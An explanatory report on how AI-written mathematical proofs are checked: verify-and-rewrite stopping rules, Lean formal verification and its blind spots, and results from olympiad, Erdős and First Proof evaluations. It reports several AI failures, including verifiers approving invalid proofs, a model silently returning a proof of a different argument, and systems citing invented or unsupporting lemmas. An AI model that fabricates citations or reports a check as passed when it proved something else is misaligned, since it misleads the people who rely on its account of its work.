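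Results from repeated checking improved as models did. In 2025, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems by combining publicly available models with repeated rounds of verification and refinement. Their pipeline accepted a solution only after it had passed the verifier repeatedly. DeepSeekMath-V2's scores, as judged by its own verifier, also rose when it was allowed more attempts to refine a proof.

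### A rule for stopping

In July 2026, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, turned the formula into a rule for a single answer. Let b be the probability that the current answer is correct. Rewriting gains (1 − b)α on average and loses bβ, so another round is worthwhile only if

(1 − b)α > bβ

which is the same as b < α/(α + β). The threshold depends only on how well the model rewrites. The verifier's error rates matter because the system uses them to estimate b.

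Suppose half of the initial answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If it gives eight verdicts and six are acceptances, the odds that the answer is correct are

(0.8/0.4)⁶ × (0.2/0.6)² ≈ 7.1 to 1

so b is about 88%. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the threshold is 80% and the system should stop. If only five verdicts are acceptances, b is about 54% and the system should rewrite the answer. With a damage rate of 0.2 instead of 0.05, the threshold would be 50%, and even five acceptances would be enough to stop.

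Wu and colleagues estimate the verifier's error rates from repeated verdicts, without knowing which answers are correct. They estimate the repair and damage rates from up to 300 answers whose correctness they know before and after rewriting. The calculation of b treats the eight verdicts as independent, so an error that verdicts share can make the system much too confident.

Tests of the rule used small open models, most with three to eight billion parameters, and problems whose answers a program could check. These included school arithmetic, contest problems with short answers, and programming tasks, but no proofs. In the main stress test, the model that rewrote answers received a corrupted copy of the problem, while the verifier saw the original. In one problem, the corrupted copy changed a charge for every 10 minutes to a charge for every 17 minutes. The initial answer, 75 dollars, was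 correct, but only four of the verifier's eight votes accepted it. The model then changed the answer to 40 dollars, which would have been reasonable for the corrupted problem, and six of eight votes accepted this wrong answer.

The table shows the share of correct final answers in three of the tests. Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3 8B are open models that wrote, judged and rewrote the answers.

| Test | No rewriting | Five rewrites every time | Stopping rule |
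|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, correct problem statements | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, corrupted statements for rewriting | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, corrupted statements for rewriting | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% |

In the Qwen test, the rule avoided nearly all the harm from corrupted statements, but its small advantage over not rewriting at all could be due to chance. The corruption guaranteed a high damage rate, so the drop to 11.6% doesn't show that ordinary rewriting is dangerous. When the statements were correct, the damage rate was only 2% and the repair rate was 42%, which gives a threshold of about 95%, and always rewriting five times worked best.

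In the Llama test, the rule failed because the verifier accepted 39% of correct answers and 36% of wrong ones. Its verdicts barely separated correct answers from wrong ones, and the estimates of its error rates were badly wrong. For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a simpler fallback that keeps the old answer unless the new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. The fallback scored 79.3%, almost as high as the score without rewriting.

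Applying the stopping rule to proofs would require people to judge up to 300 pairs, each consisting of a proof before and after rewriting. For research proofs, this would take a great deal of expert time, and the rates might not carry over to the next problem.

### Rewriting from the first error

A developer can also lower the damage rate by changing less of the solution. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that breaks a solution into an ordered list of claims and checks them one at a time. The checker can use software for algebra and exact calculation. It stops at the first claim that fails, and another model uses a diagnosis of the failure to rework the solution from that point.

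Some of the claims are about whether the solution is complete. If a problem asks for all real roots of an equation, substituting the proposed roots back in can confirm that each one works, but it can't show that none are missing. The method would also check a claim such as "all solutions of x² = 4 have been found" at the point where the solution relies on it.

Zou and colleagues tested four models on 170 contest problems with short answers, allowing up to three turns of checking and correction. Average accuracy rose from 42.2% to 63.8%, while the best rival method reached 50.3%. The process corrected 152 wrong answers, a repair rate of about 39%, and spoiled five right ones, a damage rate of about 2%. Both rates are for the whole process rather than a single turn.

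With those rates, the formula gives a limit of about 96%, but there is little reason to expect further turns to reach it. The formula assumes a constant repair rate, whereas the wrong answers that remain after each turn tend to be harder to fix. Most of the improvement came by the first stopping point the researchers examined, probably because the easiest mistakes were fixed first.

Accuracy fell slightly on the 30 problems that all four models had solved at the start. The formula predicts this, because rewriting can only do damage when every answer is already correct. With one DeepSeek model, the method used about 89,000 tokens per problem, compared with 36,000 for the best rival method. It also had access to software that most of the rivals lacked. These results concern final answers, and nobody has yet measured the same repair and damage rates for written proofs.

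### Eight rounds of olympiad proofs

NVIDIA's system writes proofs and limits the damage from bad rewrites by keeping the originals. It stores every proof in a pool with its scores and criticisms, and adds each rewritten proof as a new entry. A bad rewrite therefore wastes computation but does no other harm unless the verifier mistakenly ranks it above a correct proof.

In the first round, the three versions of Nemotron write 384 proofs of each problem, using eight sets of instructions. If the panel accepts none of them, the system selects up to 16 of the highest-ranked proofs, attaches up to eight criticisms to each, and has all three versions rewrite the proofs. This produces 192 new proofs per round. The search lasts at most eight rounds.

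Moshkov and colleagues tested this combined system on 30 difficult problems. They also tested searches in which one version did all the writing, judging and rewriting. The table shows the outside jury's total score for accepted proofs, out of 210, with the number of problems that had an accepted proof in brackets.

| Round | General | Reinforcement-trained | Imitation-trained | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
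| 1 | 34 (5) | 47 (7) | 70 (10) | 91 (13) |
| 2 | 72 (12) | 82 (12) | 98 (14) | 160 (23) |
| 3 | 93 (15) | 109 (16) | 112 (16) | 167 (24) |
| 4 | 114 (18) | 137 (20) | 126 (18) | 167 (24) |
| 5 | 128 (20) | 137 (20) | 140 (20) | 167 (24) |
| 6 | 142 (22) | 151 (22) | 147 (21) | 167 (25) |
| 7 | 142 (22) | 151 (22) | 147 (21) | 167 (25) |
| 8 | 145 (23) | 152 (23) | 147 (21) | 167 (25) |
| 8, plus the best remaining proof for each unsolved problem | 162 (23) | 180 (23) | 165 (21) | 188 (25) |

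The combined system gained 69 points in round 2, 7 in round 3 and none after that. The only proof it accepted later, in round 6, was the one with the invalid symmetry argument, which the jury scored 0. This kind of mistake becomes more likely as a search gets longer. Suppose a problem has no correct proof in the pool and the panel has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting each wrong one. Five more rounds would add 960 proofs, and the panel would have about a 62% chance of accepting at least one of them.

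The searches with a single version kept gaining until round 6 or later, so three rounds is not a general limit. The combined system began with three times as many proofs, which may partly explain why it levelled off sooner. Its pool also contained proofs that deserved credit but that the panel had not accepted, and submitting the highest-ranked proof for each of the five remaining problems added 21 points.

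The researchers also examined whether it was better to start with more proofs from one version or to add another version. Doubling the reinforcement-trained version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the number of accepted problems from 13 to 14. The jury's score for the best proof of each problem rose from 135 to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the imitation-trained version cost about the same and raised that score to 159. With 128 attempts from each version, the imitation-trained version solved five problems that the other had not, and doubling the other version's attempts recovered only one of those five. (These counts use a more lenient rule, under which eight passes from the reinforcement-trained version are enough.)

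Cutting back on the verdicts that guide the search was a mistake. In an earlier experiment, Moshkov and colleagues replaced the usual 64 verdicts per proof with three quick ones and sent only the top 32 proofs for rewriting. They took problems that the standard system had solved in round 2 or later and traced each accepted proof back to its first-round draft. In 44% of cases, the quick check would have discarded that draft. Human experts graded 14 of the proofs that would have been lost and found 13 fully correct; the problem statement for the other one had missing assumptions. Extra verdicts can therefore help rank flawed proofs even when they no longer help decide which proofs are correct.

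### Where the olympiad search stalled

The system took part officially in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It received full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. It found all six submitted proofs within the first 100 minutes of searching each day, and the rest of the four and a half hours brought no improvement.

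The system's own verifiers and the outside jury that later graded the proofs both estimated the total at about 32 points, roughly two more than the official score. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, for which the model judges gave about four points in total and the official graders gave two. Moshkov and colleagues interpret this as a blind spot shared by both sets of judges. That is plausible, since the jury's models (GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude) come from different companies than Nemotron. But the gap is small, and human graders can also disagree about partial credit. The panel had not accepted either proof, so the overestimate is less serious than a false accept.

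The researchers left the search running after the contest. In round 8, more than eight hours in and after hours without progress, the system produced a new solution to Problem 6. Its verifiers did not accept this one either, but they ranked it above the submitted proof. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave it four points out of seven. The extra search used about 610 million tokens and 890 GPU hours. A rule that stopped the search as soon as scores levelled off would have missed the three-point gain on Problem 6 but lost nothing on Problem 3, where the longer search found no better proof.

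## What does translating the steps into a computer-checked language add?

All three versions of NVIDIA's olympiad model approved the proof with the invalid symmetry argument every time they checked it. A formal proof checker can't make that kind of error, because it applies fixed rules of logic instead of predicting whether an argument is sound. But a person or, more often, a model first has to translate the proof into a formal language, and the translation can be wrong.

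### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a theorem works like a function in a computer program. Mathlib, Lean's main library, has a version of the extreme value theorem that takes two inputs: a proof that a set is compact (for sets of real numbers, closed and bounded) and a proof that f is continuous on that set. It outputs a proof that f is bounded there. To use this theorem on (0,1), a model has to supply a proof that (0,1) is compact. No such proof exists, so Lean rejects the step, however confidently it is worded.

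People and models mostly write short commands, which other programs expand into a complete proof. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference in that proof, so mistakes in the other programs can't let a false theorem through. A proof can also build on anything in Lean's library, Mathlib, which has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, according to Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

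### What a reader still has to trust

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. If a model writes the closed interval [0,1] when translating the false claim about the open interval (0,1), Lean will accept a proof, because the new claim is true.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a translation can go wrong. A plausible translation states that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody could prove it in Lean, which would at least expose the mistake, but a mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would not be exposed this way.

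The code may also prove less than the paper. Of 290 recent OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI had not claimed otherwise.

Checking a formal statement means reading every definition it uses that experts haven't already reviewed. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project where this is manageable, because the main statements and their supporting definitions fill 170 lines, less than a hundredth of the whole project. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000.

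Unproved assumptions can enter a computer-checked proof in several ways. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that stands in for a missing proof, and *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) warns that a project can compile while its central theorem depends on one. A program can find these placeholders and list the axioms a theorem uses. Most of Mathlib needs only three standard axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice. An extra condition in the theorem itself is harder to spot. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a translation that assumed key facts from the proof instead of deriving them. Four experts found 21 mismatches between that project's output and the source papers, all in code that Lean had accepted with no placeholders.

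The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. Lean's developers published two reports on kernel bugs in August 2026. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), says AI agents are very effective at finding such bugs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided a version of set theory is consistent. But the official kernel checked that proof, and the software that runs con-leche could still have faults, so using several independent kernels is safer than using one.

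### Turning a solution into small theorems

Pseudo-formalization keeps a proof in ordinary language and has a model judge each block. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, hand each step of a solution to Lean instead. One of their problems says that n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and asks for the remainder of (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6). A model's solution replaces the product with 4 × 6 × 1. Safe checks that step as follows:

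1. GPT-4o translates the step into a small theorem: if n leaves remainder 2, then the two products leave the same remainder. It can also decide that a step, such as a summary, needs no check.
2. Lean tests whether the theorem is well formed. GPT-4o gets up to three attempts.
3. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a model trained to write Lean proofs, makes up to 16 attempts to prove it, and Lean checks them.
4. The step gets one of four labels: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or translated but not proved.

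A small neural network turns the sequence of labels into a score for the whole solution. Safe combines this with the score from a process reward model, which reads the original text:

(Lean score)^α × (reward-model score)^(1−α)

The constant α sets the weight of the Lean evidence. Safe then picks the highest-scoring of five solutions. The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer on MATH-500.

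| Method | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-Math 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 26.1% | 49.1% | 40.8% | 76.9% |
| Lean labels alone | 33.0% | 55.1% | 48.2% | 78.9% |
| Best single reward model | 34.7% | 58.1% | 49.7% | 79.8% |
| Best pair of reward models | 35.6% | 59.6% | 50.1% | 79.8% |
| Safe | 36.3% | 60.0% | 52.4% | 80.4% |
| At least one of the five is correct | 48.9% | 70.8% | 62.6% | 87.8% |

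The Lean labels contain useful information, since using them to pick a solution beats picking one at random, even though the network doesn't take the text as input. But Safe beats the best pair of ordinary reward models by only 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points, and it needs roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a process reward model. These scores measure the accuracy of final answers, so they don't show how well Safe detects invalid steps.

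### An unproved step may still be correct

Liu and colleagues collected 30,809 of these small theorems, and the prover proved 81.2% of them. The steps behind the other 18.8% may still be correct. GPT-4o may have mistranslated a correct step into a false theorem or left out a premise, or the prover may have run out of attempts. The success rate for geometry, which is awkward to express in Lean, was only 72.3%.

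Suppose that 95% of steps are correct, and that the prover succeeds on 85% of the correct steps and, because of bad translations, on 5% of the wrong ones. It will then prove 81% of all steps, which is close to the real figure. Three quarters of the steps it fails to prove will be correct, so a system that treated every failure as an error would mostly reject correct steps.

This happens with whole proofs too. *LeanSide* (2026) used 137 proofs from its user studies to test a system that checks written proofs in Lean. The system marked 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete.

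Proving the negation of a claim in Lean can provide evidence against the claim. For the bounded-function claim, a prover could show that 1/x is continuous on (0,1) but unbounded there. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) reports that its system proved 20 of the 29 results in a paper on neural causal models and refuted two that could not be repaired. A refutation counts against a paper only if the formal statement accurately expresses the paper's claim.

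Even when the formal proof of a step succeeds, the step's conclusion may be false. The Safe system takes the previous line as a premise, so it accepts a step that follows validly from a false line. *FaithSieve* (2026) therefore treats a Lean result as strong evidence only when the Lean statement concerns the right inference and expresses it faithfully.

### Listing the premises in logic

In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) translate steps into first-order logic, which has symbols for "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". A program called a solver checks whether each step follows from what is already established. If it doesn't, a model looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common sense, and the solver checks again. The researchers tested the method on logic puzzles, tax law and biomedicine, not on mathematics.

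In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for benefits in 2023. The source document supplies the rule that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify. The step "Charlie is at most 18" follows from his birth year only after the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The final output lists every premise with its origin, much like Sun's sets Γ and Σ.

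VeriCoT distinguishes between steps that fail because they contradict what is already established, lack sufficient premises, or can't be translated. Only a contradiction directly suggests an error, and that error may be in a premise or a translation rather than in the step itself.

Most chains of reasoning that failed validation in these tests still reached the correct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 80% of the tax-law questions correctly, but VeriCoT validated only 15% of its chains. About five out of six chains with a correct answer failed. Of the validated chains, 87% had correct answers, compared with 80% overall. The difference was larger on the logic puzzles, where 94% of validated chains had correct answers, compared with 76% overall.

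In VeriCoT, as in Sun's method, a false claim can pass if the model supplies a misremembered theorem as a premise, because the solver can't check whether premises are true. VeriCoT therefore has a model judge the premises, but that model may make the same error. Lean would require a proof of the misremembered theorem, unless the translation had made it an assumption of the theorem being proved.

### Repairing a translation without a reference

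Developers who translate thousands of statements rarely have a correct translation of each to compare against. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) combine a formal checker with language models that judge whether each symbol has the right meaning, each formal statement matches its source, and every claim is present. A model then rewrites whatever failed, for up to five rounds.

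Lean accepted 91.4% of the final translations of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate theorems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the translations, judged only 75.6% to be both valid and faithful. That figure is probably too high, because the model missed 72% of the unfaithful translations that people identified. In a sample labelled by people, repair raised the share of correct translations from 52% to 60%.

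Xu and colleagues also prove that a correct translation can become wrong only if a check first rejects it, because the process stops once every check passes. Checks wrongly rejected correct translations in 16% of the sampled ProofNet problems, but no correct translation in that sample became wrong. On a set of everyday inferences, checked with a different proof assistant, rewriting corrected 16% of the problems and introduced errors in 8%. The process also kept some meaning-changing rewrites because they did better on the formal check, even when a judge had flagged the change.

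*MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a retrieval step, in which a model searches Mathlib for relevant definitions before translating a statement. The model then gets up to three attempts at the translation, with error messages from Lean and criticism from a judge as feedback. Of the 367,000 translations kept, 69% came from the first attempt.

On three sets of algebra problems, a single attempt by GPT-OSS-120B passed both checks 26% of the time. Retrieval alone raised this to 29%, while feedback alone and three independent attempts each reached 41%. Combining retrieval and feedback reached 48%, and this combination also worked best for a larger Qwen3 model. GPT-OSS-120B judged the translations from both models, including its own. Its judgments matched human labels on 89% of 200 examples, but about one in eight of the translations it accepted in that sample was wrong.

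### Mistakes in statements that experts had reviewed

People make translation errors too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians with Lean experience spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers from a leading journal. They reviewed every statement in depth, but audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself was missing an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one paper bounds a positive number by a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ = 1 because log 1 = 0.

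Browning and colleagues fixed the mistakes before release, and nobody had found another by October 2026. By then AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 statements in Lean, so those 40 can't contain a mistake that makes them false. Formal Conjectures, a larger collection of open and solved problems, had needed 511 corrections across its 3,604 statements.

Experts can also disagree about what counts as faithful. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) found a translation that one expert-curated test accepted and another marked as defective. A textbook theorem about "a vector space V" may depend on a convention stated chapters earlier, such as whether its scalars are real or complex numbers, so a reviewer who sees only the theorem can't tell whether a translation is faithful.

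### A valid proof of a different argument

Even when the theorem is stated perfectly in Lean, a Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof is correct. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a faulty written proof of a true statement that became a correct Lean proof using a different argument. In another test, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a correct argument into Lean. The model left out a change of basis and returned a valid proof that worked differently.

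Suppose a model claims that x² is bounded on (0,1) by the extreme value theorem. It could prove in Lean that x² is less than 1 there and report that the proof has passed, without checking whether the theorem justifies the claim.

Lean can accept a formal proof whose steps differ from those of the written proof, since its logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) proposes a stricter standard for translating Euclid's proofs. Each written step must have a faithful formal counterpart, in the same order, and the facts it cites must appear earlier in the formal proof. Programs can check the order and the citations, but someone must still judge whether each formal step means the same as the written one.

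### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, too long for anyone to read in a day, but the Lean community certified it the next day.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. In Mathlib's version, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement more than a year before the proof, so nobody had tailored the statement to fit the proof.

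The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four tests from Xena's post:

- **Statement:** experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's version.
- **Compilation:** dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- **Match:** two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
- **Validity:** several kernels accepted the proof, including con-leche. They checked an exported copy, which hidden malicious code in the original files could not affect.

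In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026) confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. His records also show that a check can fail because of the checker's limits rather than an error in the proof. An older version of the kernel con-leche declined the proof because it didn't support one kind of definition, but a newer version accepted it. Another kernel ran out of its allotted steps on five files, which passed with a higher limit.

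Together, these checks establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and people can accept the result without trusting Claude or Anthropic. The checks don't cover whether any explanation in English is correct, and a human-readable account was still unfinished in late November.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the formal proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six proof-checking kernels accepted it the next day after a five-hour run. The rewrite replaced nearly all of the code but kept the theorem statements unchanged, so the earlier review of those statements still applied.

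## How have these checks fared in research mathematics?

Few AI-written research proofs receive as much scrutiny as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did. Usually a model checks the proofs first, and mathematicians read only the proofs that pass. Several groups have published records of what the mathematicians found.

### Aletheia and 700 Erdős problems

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, February 2026) introduced Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini Deep Think, a version of Gemini for hard reasoning problems. Aletheia combines a generator, a verifier and what Ju and colleagues call a reviser, which rewrites proofs that the verifier finds flaws in. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it also uses Google Search and web browsing to check theorems, which should make it less likely to invent them.

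If this cycle doesn't produce a proof that the verifier accepts, Aletheia can answer "No solution found" or return nothing. Its designers suspect that many mathematicians would prefer a system that solves fewer problems but makes fewer mistakes, because experts have little time to check its answers.

In December 2025, the team ran an earlier version of Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the 212 answers that Aletheia returned as potentially correct.

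| Human verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős did not mean to ask | 50 |
| Correct, and Aletheia had found the solution in the literature | 5 |
| Correct, but people later found an earlier solution | 3 |
| Correct and apparently new, at least in part | 5 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 137 were wrong, so fewer than a third of the verifier's approvals were justified. These counts are approximate, because most of the initial graders were non-specialists working quickly. The verifier still saved the experts a lot of reading, since they could ignore the other 488 problems. We don't know how many correct proofs it discarded on those problems. Even if it discarded none, Aletheia gave wrong answers to 137, or 22%, of the 625 problems it failed to solve.

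If the team had announced only its 13 meaningful successes, readers could not have calculated the system's error rate. Thirteen correct answers could come from a system that is always right when it claims a solution, or from one that produces ten wrong answers for every right one. Readers also need to know how many problems the system tried and how many answers it put forward as correct.

The 50 correct answers to the wrong question had several causes. Nobody had given Aletheia the website's conventions, so it sometimes used a different valid meaning of a technical term. Some statements had lost a condition in copying, and a few were wrong in Erdős's own papers. Aletheia gave a correct, non-trivial solution to Problem 75 as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts pointed out that he had misstated the problem he had in mind. A Lean proof of the printed statement would also have solved the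 wrong problem.

Searching for earlier solutions took longer than checking the mathematics. What the team and outside experts found in the literature reduced the number of apparently new results from nine to five. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered Problem 1089, and Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's logs to make sure it had not copied the three rediscovered solutions, but it could still have absorbed them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". They also say none of the five new results would be enough for a research paper by itself, and they count only four in their later paper.

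### First Proof's first round

Unlike the problems on Bloom's website, which had been public for years, First Proof's ten questions were lemmas from the organisers' own unpublished work, each with a proof of at most five pages. The organisers released the questions on 5 February 2026 and the answers just over a week later. Anyone could take part, and there was no official grading, so the scores from this round come from the companies' own expert panels and from public discussion.

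*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two versions of Aletheia with different underlying models. Neither version produced an answer to questions 1, 3, 4 or 6. At least two academic mathematicians, some with ties to Google, assessed the answers to each of the other six questions. An answer counted as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions.

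| Question | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (representation theory) | Correct | Correct |
| 5 (algebraic topology) | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 (symmetry groups and manifolds) | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 (smoothing surfaces) | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 (tensors from camera images) | Correct | Correct |
| 10 (tensor decomposition) | Correct | Correct |

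Google's headline result was six of ten questions solved. This counts the better of the two answers to each question, which the team chose using its own expertise. The experts unanimously accepted eight of the 12 separate answers, split on one and rejected three. That is much better than the Erdős result, though the agent and its underlying models had both improved and the questions were different.

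Question 7 had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book. It took about ten times as much computation as anything the team had seen before, partly because Aletheia needed more exchanges with its verifier before a proof passed. Version A's proof was still wrong, as was the last proof that NVIDIA's olympiad system accepted in its long search.

The team then had Gemini review every answer as if for a leading journal. In this second check, Gemini found a wrong answer to question 3 that version B had submitted. Gemini also rated version A's answer to question 7 as fixable and revised it, but the revision still used the false multiplication rule for the Euler characteristic. Sun later used both versions' answers to question 7 to test step-by-step verification.

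The experts split over question 8 because they applied different standards of proof. Three specialists had accepted version B's answer before the deadline. A mathematician at Google then had doubts, so the team asked more people. The experts largely agreed that the answer contained no outright errors and that the passage extending the smoothing from the corners to the edges was sketchy. They disagreed about whether supplying the missing detail counted as a minor revision.

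Aletheia's citations also fell short of what First Proof had asked for. Many answers cited theorems without giving their exact numbers, even though Gemini's reviewing prompt included this check. Feng and colleagues argue that the citations still met the usual standard of the literature.

OpenAI's internal model solved about five of the ten First Proof problems, according to the expert reviews that *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* cites. OpenAI initially thought another answer was likely to be correct, but changed its assessment after criticism from experts and the wider community. The model had help, so this result doesn't measure what it can do alone. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* says that the company passed material between the model and ChatGPT for verification, and that for some problems people chose the best of a few attempts. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of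 Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes OpenAI as saying that staff sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, and objects that this broke First Proof's rules. OpenAI said the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

A smaller effort, *A First Proof Sprint* (Corneli, 2026), used Claude to write proofs and Codex to criticise them, and produced drafts for all ten questions in under two hours. All ten seemed solved at first, but checking lowered the count. After about 55 hours of work, Corneli listed six as closed, three as partly proved and one as dependent on extra assumptions. These are Corneli's own verdicts, so the true number of correct proofs could be lower.

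### The refereed rounds

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the systems themselves. Each system had 24 hours and no human help, and two or three referees graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. The organisers had tried the ten questions on several models beforehand, with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of them. The results therefore cover only questions that those models could not solve quickly, and a model would probably do better on typical lemmas.

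Between them, the four systems solved seven questions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five for $117, and ProofCouncil, which academics built mainly on the same model, solved seven for about $3,200. Running a model through extra rounds of work can help, but here it made the work about 27 times as expensive.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, a correct and comprehensible proof could pass however bad its citations were. This rule mattered because referees found reference or attribution faults in 23 of the 39 answers. In 12 of those, at least one citation was wrong, was invented or did not support the claim. The other 11 only left out work they should have cited.

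Two of the rejected answers had faults that a good citation check should catch. One question was a variant of a theorem by Richard Schwartz about how short a strip of paper can be if its ends join to make a Möbius band. Momus, a system from Princeton, applied the theorem, which assumes that the paper bends without stretching, even though the question allowed maps that stretch some lengths and shrink others. On a probability question, the system from UCLA relied on two lemmas that it presented as consequences of published papers. The referees could not find either lemma in those papers, and they constructed a counterexample to one of the lemmas.

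The third round, in October 2026, introduced a penalty for wrong answers. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, a missing answer scored 0, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, submitting an answer that is right with probability p earns an average of

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so a system should submit only if it thinks the answer is more likely right than wrong.

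First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten questions at a cost of $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven at a cost of $36. Each question had a correct answer from at least one system. Every answer from Humanize, a system built on the open model Kimi K3, contained major errors.

The penalty did lead one system to decline some questions. Siege, which Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). But only three of its five submitted answers were correct, a smaller share than Astra's seven out of ten. With so few answers, the difference could easily be chance, but the results give no sign that Siege was good at recognising its own mistakes.

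Citations had improved by October but were still a weak point. Referees judged them adequate in four of Astra's ten answers and in seven from ProofCouncil, which used Astra as a base model.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, while First Proof's third round was under way, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), first published in the New York Times, describes a mathematical community split between excitement and alarm. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had yet proved.

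The manuscripts cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

Lean was the strongest check before release, but it covered less than half of the manuscripts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* puts the unverified share at about half. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that 300 of the 719 manuscripts remaining the following day had Lean proofs, which leaves 58% without one. Even for the manuscripts with Lean proofs, Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the intended theorems. Xena later found and counted such mismatches in OpenAI's Lean code.

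A sign error came to light almost immediately in a geometry proof and invalidated its main result. Two other manuscripts depended on that result, so OpenAI withdrew all three within 24 hours. It revised another 14 within days. OSVerify later found mistakes in 11 OpenAI preprints.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but this isn't its error rate, because mathematicians could have read only a small part of such a large collection in a few days. If they had carefully read a tenth of it, 17 faulty manuscripts would be nearly a quarter of what they read. Unless the rest are flawless, people will find more faults as they read more.

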